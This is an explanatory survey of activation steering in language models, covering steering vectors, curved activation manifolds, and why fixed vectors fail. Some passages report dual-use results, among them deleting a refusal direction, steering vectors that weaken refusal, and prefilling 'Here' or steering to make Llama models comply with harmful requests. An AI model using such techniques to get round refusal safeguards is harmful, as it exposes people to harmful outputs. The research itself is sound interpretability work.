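# Steering and probing language models along curved manifolds

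## Steering vectors, curved sets of activations and paths between points

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, without changing the weights or the prompt. Usually, an experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer to make the model, for example, more sycophantic or less likely to refuse. The method takes little compute and often works, but a vector that works on one prompt can fail on the next, and adding a large vector tends to degrade the text.

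One proposed explanation is that the vectors a model produces in ordinary use lie along curves, or in separate clumps, inside a much larger space, so a push in a straight line can leave the region where the model normally operates. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes searching for the right geometry instead of the right direction. It is still an open question whether curvature is the cause, and stating the question precisely takes some mathematics.

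### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. At any one token position the update in layer l is a sum, which Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

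Here a(l) is the output of the attention mechanism, which takes as input the vectors at this and earlier positions, and m(l) is the output of the MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. Because each layer adds to the sum, anything an experimenter adds at layer 13 is also part of the input to later layers. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final activation h with a stored vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y is the next token is proportional to exp(h·γ(y)).

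Where does the steering vector come from? *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used the difference between the activations of just two prompts, for example one expressing love and one expressing hate. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs, and their recipe became a standard one. Each pair is the same multiple-choice question, followed once by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations at those letters, then over N pairs

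v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻),

and at run time the experimenter applies the update

h ← h + αv

at every position after the user's prompt. The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. The examples need not come in matched pairs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, define v as the mean activation over one dataset minus the mean over a contrasting one, such as harmful and harmless requests. Besides α there are the layer, the position at which to extract v and the position at which to inject it, which *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) treats as separate settings.

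On Llama 2 13B Chat, adding Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on held-out questions, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had little effect. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Larger multipliers made free-form answers worse, so the researchers limited their size. Making a vector took under five minutes on one GPU.

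The steering vector v does not depend on the activation h, so it moves every prompt's activation the same distance in the same direction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for using one steering vector on every prompt is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent features of their input (sentiment, language, the gender of a noun) as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and count 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The strong version of the hypothesis holds that all features are directions, so a single counterexample would refute it. The weak version holds that some features are, which is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can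 always reply that the counterexample was not one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the model, layer, feature and dataset whenever they claim that a representation is linear.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a concept as linearly encoded if there is one unit vector u such that, for every pair of inputs that differ only in that concept, the difference between their representations is a positive multiple of u. If that holds, the average of these differences points in the right direction for all prompts. Adding it should raise the probability of the concept, a condition that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes in its definition. If concepts that can vary independently also have perpendicular vectors under a suitable inner product, then steering one doesn't change the others.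 According to *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), steering should be stable and lossless in this idealised setting.

The theory behind this is sound only at the last layer. Leaving aside the rescaling that most models apply just before the output, the log-odds between two candidate tokens y and y′ are h·(γ(y) − γ(y′)). Adding αv to h changes them by αv·(γ(y) − γ(y′)), so a fixed vector has the same effect on log-odds whatever h is. This argument doesn't apply at a middle layer, because the layers after it are not linear. Lee and colleagues point out that the main theorems cover only the last layer, while experiments mostly find that steering and linear readout are strongest in the middle. One study in their survey found the peak at layer 15 of 28.

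Reading a concept also differs from changing it, and a direction that reads a concept well may not be a good direction to steer in. A probe is a small classifier or regression that reads a property from activations. A linear probe does this by computing w·h, where w is a weight vector and h is an activation. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors behave differently under a change of coordinates. If every activation h becomes Ah, a steering vector v becomes Av, but the probe's w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. The two vectors are therefore different kinds of object, even though they have the same length.

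*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), however, takes the view that steering often works even when the hypothesis is only partly satisfied.

### Circles and helices

The best-known counterexamples to the strong version are representations of calendar terms. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle, and in Mistral 7B they found the days and months. They could interpret few other curved shapes and were unsure why, so the search is weak evidence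 that curved features are common.

They also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, they got 125 and 143 right. In early layers, changing only the day or month represented on the circle shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from another prompt. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

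Numbers gave a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the activation of a number a, in three mid-sized models, as a fixed matrix applied to the list

[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry grows steadily and each cosine–sine pair traces a circle, so with a single period T the curve is an ordinary helix. Replacing the real activation with the fitted helix in GPT-J on addition problems recovered 7.21 units of the correct answer's score, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with as many terms. On three of five other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than a generic flat approximation, so it probably doesn't fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers.

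Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by an interpretability company, adds curves for the position of characters in a line of text, and colour surfaces in image models. But finding a curve does not show how the model uses it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, asked for the month six months after August, computes 6 + 8 = 14 with its ordinary base-10 mechanisms and only then converts 14 to February. At the position where the model forms the answer, the sum emerges around layer 18, and a circle of months is reliably detectable only from layers 22 to 25.

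Engels and colleagues accept that the weekday feature is linear in the sense that its circle lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace, but they count it as non-linear because no single direction represents it. Steering along a straight line within that plane is a problem because it moves activations off the circle.

### Manifolds, metrics and geodesics

A manifold is a set that looks flat up close. A smooth curve is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional one. The tangent space at a point is the flat space that best approximates the manifold near that point. For a curve, it is the line that just touches the curve there. An activation manifold is a smooth, low-dimensional and possibly curved set near which the natural activations for some concept lie. A vector is "off-manifold" if it is far from where natural activations concentrate. A vector that no prompt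 produces exactly is not off-manifold in this sense if it lies in the middle of the natural activations.

Researchers infer such a manifold rather than observing it directly. For weekdays, they average the activations for each day to get seven centroids, then draw a smooth curve through them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) stress in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the curve between the centroids is interpolated and may or may not correspond to anything in the model.

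To speak of a shortest path one needs a rule for length. A metric G assigns a length to each small step at each point of the space. The length of a path π(t), running from t = 0 to t = 1, is the sum of its small steps:

L(π) = ∫₀¹ √( π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t) ) dt,

where π′(t) is the velocity along the path. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under the chosen metric. If G is the identity matrix everywhere, L is ordinary length and the geodesics are straight lines, so linear steering already amounts to a choice of metric. A metric that makes steps through empty regions expensive has geodesics that bend around them. There are several ways to build one, from the density of activations or from the model's outputs.

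### The week on a circle

If the seven days are spaced 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0°, then Thursday is at 154.3°. The midpoint of the straight chord from Monday to Thursday is in the direction 77.1°, but only cos(77.1°) ≈ 0.22 from the centre, where there is no day. It is 0.81 from both Tuesday and Wednesday, and not much further from Monday and Thursday (0.97) or even from Saturday on the far side (1.22). The midpoint of the arc is in the same direction but 1 from the centre, and only 0.45 from each of Tuesday and Wednesday.

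Steering along the chord also passes through the middle days faster than steering along the arc. A point moving at constant speed along the chord is nearest to Monday for the first 36% of the way, to Tuesday and Wednesday for about 14% each, and to Thursday for the last 36%. On the arc, Tuesday and Wednesday each take up a third of the path. The difference in pace would remain even if later layers ignored the activation's length and used only its angle.

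The chord is shorter than the arc, at 1.95 against 2.69. Suppose a metric keeps the ordinary length of steps on the circle and multiplies the length of steps off it by c. The arc becomes the geodesic once c exceeds 2.69/1.95, or about 1.38.

Fixed vectors work less well than chords. Adding the difference Thursday minus Monday to Tuesday gives a vector of length 1.76 that points between Wednesday and Thursday, far from Friday. Averaging does not help, because the "three days later" shifts from the seven starting days cancel exactly and the resulting steering vector is zero. A single fixed vector can move activations towards Thursday, but it cannot move every day forward by three days.

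A straight step of length s along the tangent to a circle of radius r ends, by Pythagoras, at distance √(r² + s²) from the centre. It misses the circle by √(r² + s²) − r, which is about s²/2r when s is small compared with r, so the error from a small step grows with the square of its length. With r = 1, a step of 0.1 misses by 0.005, a step of 0.2 by 0.02 and a step of 1 by 0.41. Splitting that last step into ten, each along a new tangent, reduces the total error to about 0.05. For other curves, r is the radius of the circle that fits best at that point, so quite large steps stay close to a gently curved manifold. These estimates assume that the step follows the tangent. A fixed direction is tangent to a circle at only two points, and anywhere else the error from a small step grows in direct proportion to its length.

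The days are not evenly spaced in Llama 3.1 8B, where Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. More importantly, we cannot tell from the geometry alone whether a vector of length 0.22 does any harm, because that depends on how later layers process it. Engels and colleagues set activations to points at many radii and angles in Mistral's weekday plane and concluded that the model encodes the day in the angle. To the extent that this holds, a short vector may still represent a day.

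### Adding, replacing and editing a subspace

Papers use the word "steering" for at least three operations, and it pays to keep them apart.

Adding a vector, h ← h + αv, shifts the activation while keeping the other information from the prompt. The end point depends on the starting point, so if an activation already shows the behaviour strongly, the same shift moves it even further in that direction.

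Replacing the activation with a target point, h ← h*, fixes the end point and discards everything the prompt contributed at that layer and position. Activation patching, a standard way of testing what a component does, is a replacement in which h* comes from a run on another prompt. Engels and colleagues also used replacement in their weekday test. They wrote the new day into the circular plane and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, in case the rest also encoded the day.

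Editing only a subspace lies in between. Feucht and colleagues used

h ← h + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh),

where h_c is the activation from another prompt and the columns of R are k perpendicular unit vectors, with k = 8 for weekdays and months. The k coordinates inside the subspace come from the other prompt, and everything perpendicular to them stays. With k = 1 this sets the component along a single direction to a chosen value. Setting it to zero is a popular way to delete a behaviour, but Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that zero is an arbitrary choice, because typical activations sit far from the origin. In one recurrent model, deleting the refusal component in this way produced gibberish. Resetting it to its mean over examples without refusal gave coherent text. Their correction is a plain shift, with nothing curved in it, so an edit can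 go wrong by landing in the wrong place even where the natural set is flat.

Whether to replace the activation or add to it is a separate choice from whether to follow a straight or curved path. Wurgaft and colleagues replace the activation in both of their methods, either with a point on the straight line between two centroids or with a point on the fitted curve. The two methods therefore differ only in the shape of the path, but their "linear steering" is not quite the h + αv that practitioners use. Gupta and colleagues instead add a displacement taken from the curve, h ← h + σ(u) − c, where c is the centroid of the prompt's day and σ(u) is the chosen point on the curve.

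Addition and replacement give the same result only if the activation starts exactly at its centroid, which real activations do not. Gupta and colleagues found that in web text, activations for the same weekday scatter by about 0.65 of the circle's radius, largely because the preceding words shift all seven days together. Addition preserves that shift, while replacement removes it. Comparing a curved replacement with a straight addition therefore changes two things at once, so it can't show that curvature caused the difference.

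## Recorded failures of fixed steering vectors and the competing explanations

Researchers who propose steering along curves want to fix two failures of fixed vectors besides the uneven effects and degraded text already mentioned. On some inputs, a fixed vector pushes behaviour the wrong way, which is known as anti-steering. It also changes things other than its target, such as how well the model follows instructions. There is good evidence for all four failures, but they don't show that natural activations lie on a curve, because explanations without curvature also predict them.

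### Effects that vary and reverse

Early evaluations reported averages, which hid failures on individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used Panickssery and colleagues' recipe to build a vector for each of 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a persona or an attitude, and steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21. For each question, they measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they called the steerability. A negative slope means anti-steering, where the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

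Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several, almost half the inputs had negative slopes. The distribution of slopes tended to have one peak in datasets where steering worked well overall, but often had two where it worked badly, sometimes with one below zero.

Part of this variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter, A or B, went with the behaviour so that the vector would not simply encode a letter. The vectors still worked better when the behaviour's answer had one letter than when it had the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets. Suppose steering adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the behaviour and also adds 1.5 in favour of A over B on every question. The total is +2.5 when A is the answer that shows the behaviour and −0.5 when B is. Half the inputs are then anti-steerable and the slopes form two humps,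 even though nothing in the example is curved. On some datasets, though, most of the variance remained after Tan and colleagues accounted for the letter and for whether the answer was Yes or No.

Datasets on which steering worked well in Llama also tended to work well in Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.77), so steerability seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. Vectors also transferred fairly well to prompts with added instructions, with a correlation between steerability on the original and altered prompts of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Transfer to altered prompts is a harder test of the linear representation hypothesis than most, because the hypothesis requires one direction to work everywhere, while any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough neighbourhood.

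Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 datasets from the same collection, again with Llama 2 7B Chat. With a multiplier of 1, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test inputs. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

### Lost fluency and off-target effects

The widest comparison of side effects is *Does Steering Break Your Model?* by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, with 500 target concepts. Where a method had an adjustable strength, a stronger intended effect generally came with larger side effects.

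A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. On the 2B model with English prompts, the standard difference-of-means vector raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. A prompt written to elicit the concept raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the vector still raised the concept score by 0.31, but it lowered relevance by 0.61 and fluency by 0.58, more than twice as much as in English. No activation method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without a larger average side effect.

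Weak steering sometimes improved scores it wasn't aimed at, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. This difference between directions is hard to explain if side effects come only from leaving the region of natural activations. Yang and colleagues suggest that the vector contains concepts besides the target.

### What each explanation predicts

Braun lists several hypotheses: an off-manifold shift, entangled concepts, an intervention too simple for the behaviour, a strength that doesn't suit every input, and a geometry that changes with context. Other possible explanations are a poorly estimated direction and an oversensitive output. The table below groups overly simple interventions with context-dependent geometry, because a single vector is too simple precisely when different inputs need different shifts.

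| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold shift | The push takes the activation to a place where later layers have had no training | Damage grows with distance from natural activations |
| Poorly estimated direction | Too few examples, or biased ones, give the wrong vector | More or better examples reduce the failures |
| Entangled concepts | The vector also contains other concepts | Side effects depend on the vector and reverse when its sign does |
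| Badly chosen strength | One multiplier is too large for some inputs and too small for others | A multiplier chosen for each input removes most failures |
| Context-dependent geometry | The right direction differs between inputs | Vectors computed from similar inputs work better than a global one |
| Sensitive output | Later layers greatly amplify a few directions | Removing those directions helps, though the push stays straight |

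Curvature could account for two of these rows, because a straight push leaves a curved manifold and the right direction changes along the curve. But separate flat clusters could also need different directions, and a long enough push leaves a flat cluster too. In some more specific versions of the off-manifold account, validity decays as the activation moves away from the manifold, or the push overshoots a basin (a region that later layers treat alike).

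### Is the direction wrong?

A steering vector may fail because it was computed from too few examples, which is the easiest explanation to check. Braun computed vectors from random subsets of a 500-pair set and compared them with the vector from all 500. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The subsets overlap with the full set, which inflates these similarities, but random error still seems unlikely to explain why a vector computed from 250 pairs fails on a third of inputs.

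Biased training examples are harder to rule out as an explanation. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, with or without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Vectors for the same behaviour differed widely, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet no kind of prompt clearly worked best, and the vectors from each kind anti-steered between 29% and 43% of inputs. A behaviour that was hard to steer with one kind of prompt also tended to be hard to steer with the others.

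What did predict success was agreement among the examples. Write Δ = h⁺ − h⁻ for the difference within one pair, so that the steering vector v is the average of all the Δ. Behaviours whose differences had a high average cosine with v showed larger effects and fewer reversals. So did behaviours whose positive and negative activations were well separated along v, as measured by

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2),

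where μ and σ² are the means and variances of the two groups after projection onto the line through their centroids.

The lengths of the differences, relative to their average, varied about equally in steerable and unsteerable datasets. Braun concludes that strength is not the main cause of the failures. This test is indirect because it measures how far apart the training activations are, not how strongly each test input responds to a push. The ratio of a typical Δ's length to the length of v did differ, from about 2 in the most steerable datasets to above 4 in the least steerable. Averaged over the pairs, Δ·v is exactly ‖v‖², so if the differences have similar lengths, the mean cosine is roughly one over this ratio. That gives less than 0.25 for the least steerable datasets and about 0.5 for the most steerable, so even in those the vector is at about 60° to a typical difference.

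The thesis attributes unreliable steering to non-linear representations. The evidence supports something weaker. Suppose that half the pairs differ by c + t and half by c − t, where c is the behaviour and t, perpendicular to c, is the difference between the letters A and B. The average is exactly c, but each pair's cosine with it is only

‖c‖ / √(‖c‖² + ‖t‖²),

which is 0.25 when t is 3.9 times as long as c. A curve would make the differences disagree, but so does this mixture of two flat features. Braun does acknowledge that the findings are correlational.

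Braun also fitted linear classifiers, which separated the positive and negative activations almost completely even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is very weak evidence that a good direction exists and that averaging misses it, because a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels. The separation was also measured on the same activations that were used to train the classifiers.

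Another explanation concerns how a steering direction relates to the model's output. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the model's output matrix to activations at each layer and counted how often the top-scoring token was the correct answer. For 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the highest accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering could work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. For continents, the accuracy reached 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama 8B. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, it stayed below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. On this account, a vector fails when it doesn't point towards the right tokens, and the shape of the natural activations isn't needed to explain the failure.

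Billa also trained a small non-linear network to decode the answers at each layer. For sequences such as the days of the week, in Gemma 2 2B, Billa could decode 91% of answers by layer 5 with the network, but none before layer 18 with the output matrix. Billa treats this gap as a sign of non-linear encoding, but only the network was trained for this task, and a trained linear map might have done as well. The information could lie in a flat subspace that only later layers align with the output matrix.

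Results from Yang and colleagues give some support to the explanation that the choice of direction is at fault. Methods that train their intervention generally balanced effect and side effects better than those that compute a direction from averages. But several of the trained methods also adapt to the activation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the direction.

### Sensitivity of the output

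A steering vector can point in nearly the right direction and still not work as intended if later layers amplify a small part of it. In Billa's tests on Gemma 2 2B, steering worked worst at the layers where small random nudges changed the output most, with rank correlations between −0.73 and −0.99 depending on the task. Steering performance and sensitivity to nudges both change with depth, which may explain part of the correlation.

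Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the particular directions responsible. They chose a token y that would begin the desired response, for example "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss of a steering vector v as

L(v) = E[−log p(y | x, h + αv)],

averaged over prompts x. The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v. If u is a unit vector, uᵀHu measures how fast the slope of the loss changes as v moves along u. The eigenvectors of H with the largest absolute eigenvalues are the sharp directions, and those with the smallest are the flat ones.

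Let g be the function that later layers compute from the steered activation, z = g(h + αv) the resulting logits, J the matrix of first derivatives of g, p the output probabilities and ℓ the loss on one prompt. Then

H = α² E[ Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ) ∇²gⱼ ].

The first term is large where later layers turn a small nudge into a large change in the logits. The second term comes from the curvature of the later layers. Azizi and colleagues treat the first term as dominant and argue that pushing along a sharp direction has erratic effects because J changes from prompt to prompt.

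This is curvature of the loss, and it should not be confused with curvature of the data. The difference is plain at the last layer, where the logits are linear in the activation (leaving aside the final rescaling) and the second term is zero. With two candidate tokens y and y′, the curvature along u is

α² p(1 − p) [u·(γ(y) − γ(y′))]²,

where p is the probability of y and γ is the output vector stored for each token. This is positive whenever the model is undecided and u distinguishes the tokens, even if the natural activations fill a perfectly flat plane. Conversely, activations may lie on a circle while the loss is flat along the radius, if later layers use only the angle.

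The proposed repair, sharp removal, subtracts from v its component in the 15 sharpest directions. If that component holds a fraction ε of v's squared length, the cosine between the old and new vectors is √(1 − ε). The experiments covered 36 conditions, with four behaviours and three layers for each of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across them, ε was at most about 5%, so the cosine stayed above 0.974. Azizi and colleagues report that removal cut the directional curvature, vᵀHv/‖v‖², by a median factor of 4.

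That factor is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the sixteenth-largest, which are upper bounds on the curvature before and after removal. The actual reduction could therefore be quite different. For example, if the ratio is 4 and a vector has 5% of its squared length in the sharp directions, its curvature before removal is at most 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 times the sixteenth-largest eigenvalue, well below the first bound.

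Steering with the sharp component alone gave anti-steering on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. Azizi and colleagues counted an input as anti-steered if the undesired token was more probable than the desired one after steering, whereas Tan and colleagues measured how the scores changed with the multiplier. Random vectors gave rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, so the lower part of the range is no worse than random steering. The strong evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate was 100% at all three layers for refusal and at least 99% for sycophancy. Such consistent reversal is also odd for directions that are supposed to have erratic effects.

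The results on whole responses are more persuasive. The cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 conditions tested. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 78% of harmful requests. The original vector, which was meant to strengthen refusal, lowered this to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer, and the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. The cleaned vector also did better than a sign-flipped version of the original in all four refusal conditions where the original had the opposite of its intended effect.

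This result counts against the view that these failures come from pushing in a straight line, because the cleaned vector also pushes in a straight line. Sensitivity may not be the full explanation either. Azizi and colleagues built each vector from only 20 pairs, far fewer than the 100 to 150 at which Braun's vectors stabilized, so the removal may partly correct a noisy estimate.

The results also do not rule out an off-manifold shift. The sharp directions were almost unrelated to the 15 directions in which activations vary most, with an average cosine between the two subspaces of 0.077, comparable to that of two random subspaces. So the directions of high sensitivity are not simply those of high variance. But directions in which natural activations hardly vary lead off the manifold, and some of the sharp directions could be among them.

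### Abrupt changes without a curved manifold

As the multiplier grows, behaviour may hardly change for a while and then flip. One might take this for the moment when the activation leaves a curved region. Bigelow and colleagues give a simpler account, in which steering and examples in the prompt both add to the model's log-odds. If p is the probability of an answer that fits some persona, α the steering multiplier and N the number of examples in the prompt, their model is

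log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + cN^(1−δ),

with a, b, c and δ fitted to data. In their Bayesian reading, steering changes the model's prior belief in the persona, while the examples supply evidence.

With b = −4, a = 2 and no examples, the probability is 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% as α goes from 0 to 4 in whole steps. Equal steps in a straight line change the log-odds by equal amounts, but the two middle steps raise the probability by 38 points each and the outer two by 10 each. The jump comes from converting log-odds into probability. This conversion also means that inputs with different starting probabilities can respond very differently to the same shift, but it can't account for the variation that Tan and colleagues and Braun found, because they measured logits.

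On five persona datasets with up to 128 examples in the prompt, the model's predictions for held-out multipliers correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B were about as good. The model also predicted how many examples it takes for the persona to become more likely than not.

But Bigelow and colleagues fitted the model to averages over many prompts. With a single positive value of a, it implies that steering works in the intended direction on every input, so it cannot explain anti-steering. It also holds only for moderate strengths, up to a multiplier of 3 on three of the datasets and 1.5 on the other two. Well beyond those limits, the probability falls back towards 50% even with a long prompt of examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that steering this strongly leaves the region where the language model's beliefs are defined,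 which is an off-manifold explanation. Their results are compatible with that explanation at high strengths, but it does not seem necessary for ordinary steering on these tasks.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

Steering at very small strengths would help distinguish these explanations. Let f(h) be the log-odds of the desired answer as a function of the activation h. For small α, adding αv to the activation changes f by about α∇f(h)·v. If this dot product is negative, the input is anti-steerable even at strengths too small to move the activation a meaningful distance. Neither excessive strength nor an off-manifold shift can explain that, so the direction must be wrong for that input. If the effect starts out positive and reverses as α grows, the cause is more likely to be distance, strength or the bending of later layers. Tan and colleagues fitted slopes across strengths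 from −1.5 to 1.5, which doesn't separate the two cases.

When a steering vector's direction is wrong from the start, one can compute separate vectors for groups of inputs. If splitting the questions by answer letter removes most of the reversals, the original vector was entangled with the letter. Otherwise, a best direction that turns gradually as the concept changes, as it would around the circle of weekdays, is good evidence of a curve, while one that jumps from group to group suggests clusters.

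Explaining lost fluency requires a different comparison, between pushes that later layers amplify equally but that end at different distances from natural activations. The push that ends farther away should do more damage if distance explains the loss, and about the same damage if sensitivity does. Reversing the sign of each push would help identify entanglement, though a curved set may also produce asymmetric responses.

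A test of a curved method should also compare it with a straight method that has already had simple fixes: more examples, a multiplier tuned for each input and the removal of sharp directions. An improvement over an uncorrected difference of means is not enough to show that the curve is responsible.

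## Proofs and perturbation tests of what happens off the natural set

According to the off-manifold explanation, steering moves activations away from the ones a model produces naturally, and later layers then process the displaced activations badly. The first claim has been proved, but only for a very strict sense of "away". The second has to be tested empirically, and experiments that deliberately displace activations suggest that later layers undo much of the displacement.

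### Activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt produces a given steered activation. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random choice of the model's initial weights. They built on Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), who showed in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at their last tokens.

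Both proofs use a fact about real-analytic functions, which are functions that equal their own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of hitting a set of measure zero. A transformer made of smooth parts is a real-analytic function of its weights Θ. If h(s; Θ) is the activation for prompt s, then the squared distance between two prompts' activations,

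C(Θ) = ‖h(s′; Θ) − h(s; Θ)‖²,

is real-analytic too, and it is zero only when the activations coincide. To show that C is not zero everywhere, one setting of the weights with C > 0 is enough, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. A randomly initialised model therefore almost surely has no coincidences. Training doesn't create any, because a step of gradient descent almost never squashes a region of weights with positive volume into a set of measure zero.

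Mishra and colleagues put the steering vector v into the same expression:

C(Θ) = ‖h(s′; Θ) − h(s; Θ) − v(Θ)‖².

A difference-of-means vector is a linear combination of activations, so it is also real-analytic in the model's weights, and as before, one setting with C > 0 completes the argument. Only finitely many prompts fit in a context window, so the exceptional weights for all pairs of prompts still have measure zero. Someone could choose a vector that exactly matches another prompt's activation at one token position, but the same vector would almost surely not produce a match at the next position.

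The theorem assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, random initial weights and a finite number of training steps. It also assumes that the prompts used to compute v do not all have the same length, and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat prompts break this last condition because they all begin and end with the same template tokens, and researchers often compute refusal vectors at one of those tokens. The condition is probably worded more strictly than the argument requires. For example, when s and s′ end in different tokens, the argument fails only if every prompt in one set ends in the last token of s and every prompt in the other set ends in the last token of s′.

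Finite precision is a more serious gap. Llama 3 8B typically stores an activation as 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Each token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits to specify, so there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than activations, and some prompts must share an activation. In practice, Nikolaou and colleagues found no shared activations in billions of comparisons across six models.

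Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt one token at a time by trying tokens from the vocabulary until one gives the observed activation. It recovered every prompt from natural activations, but on activations steered with a refusal vector or an "evil" persona vector, it failed at the first token every time. When forced to take the nearest token at each position, it mostly returned the original prompt, because the steered activations were usually closer to the original token's activations than to those of any other token tried in that position. The model still answered that prompt in its ordinary way, without the steered behaviour.

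Prompts can produce the same behaviour as steering through different internal states. With 32 to 64 examples of harmful answers in the prompt, Llama 3.2 1B began to comply with harmful requests, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. Forcing its answer to begin with the word "Here" raised compliance from 16% to 96%, compared with 98% for steering. On a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist internal perturbations, forcing "Here" never worked, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time. Mishra and colleagues conclude that successfully steering a model is not evidence that a prompt could do the same.

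### Why leaving the exact set need not do harm

The natural set, meaning the activations that prompts produce, consists of isolated points, at most one for each prompt. Almost any change to an activation moves it off this set, even adding a billionth to one coordinate. Averaging the activations of many prompts about Tuesday gives a centroid that almost surely no prompt produces, and the same is true of nearly every point on a curve drawn through such centroids. Strictly speaking, manifold steering therefore leaves the natural set just as linear steering does, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

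The off-manifold explanation needs the looser sense, in which an activation is far from where natural activations concentrate. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones. Even a large distance may do no harm, because later layers can ignore the direction of the displacement. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define the behavioural null-space as the set of displacements d with

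ψ(h + d) = ψ(h) for every natural activation h,

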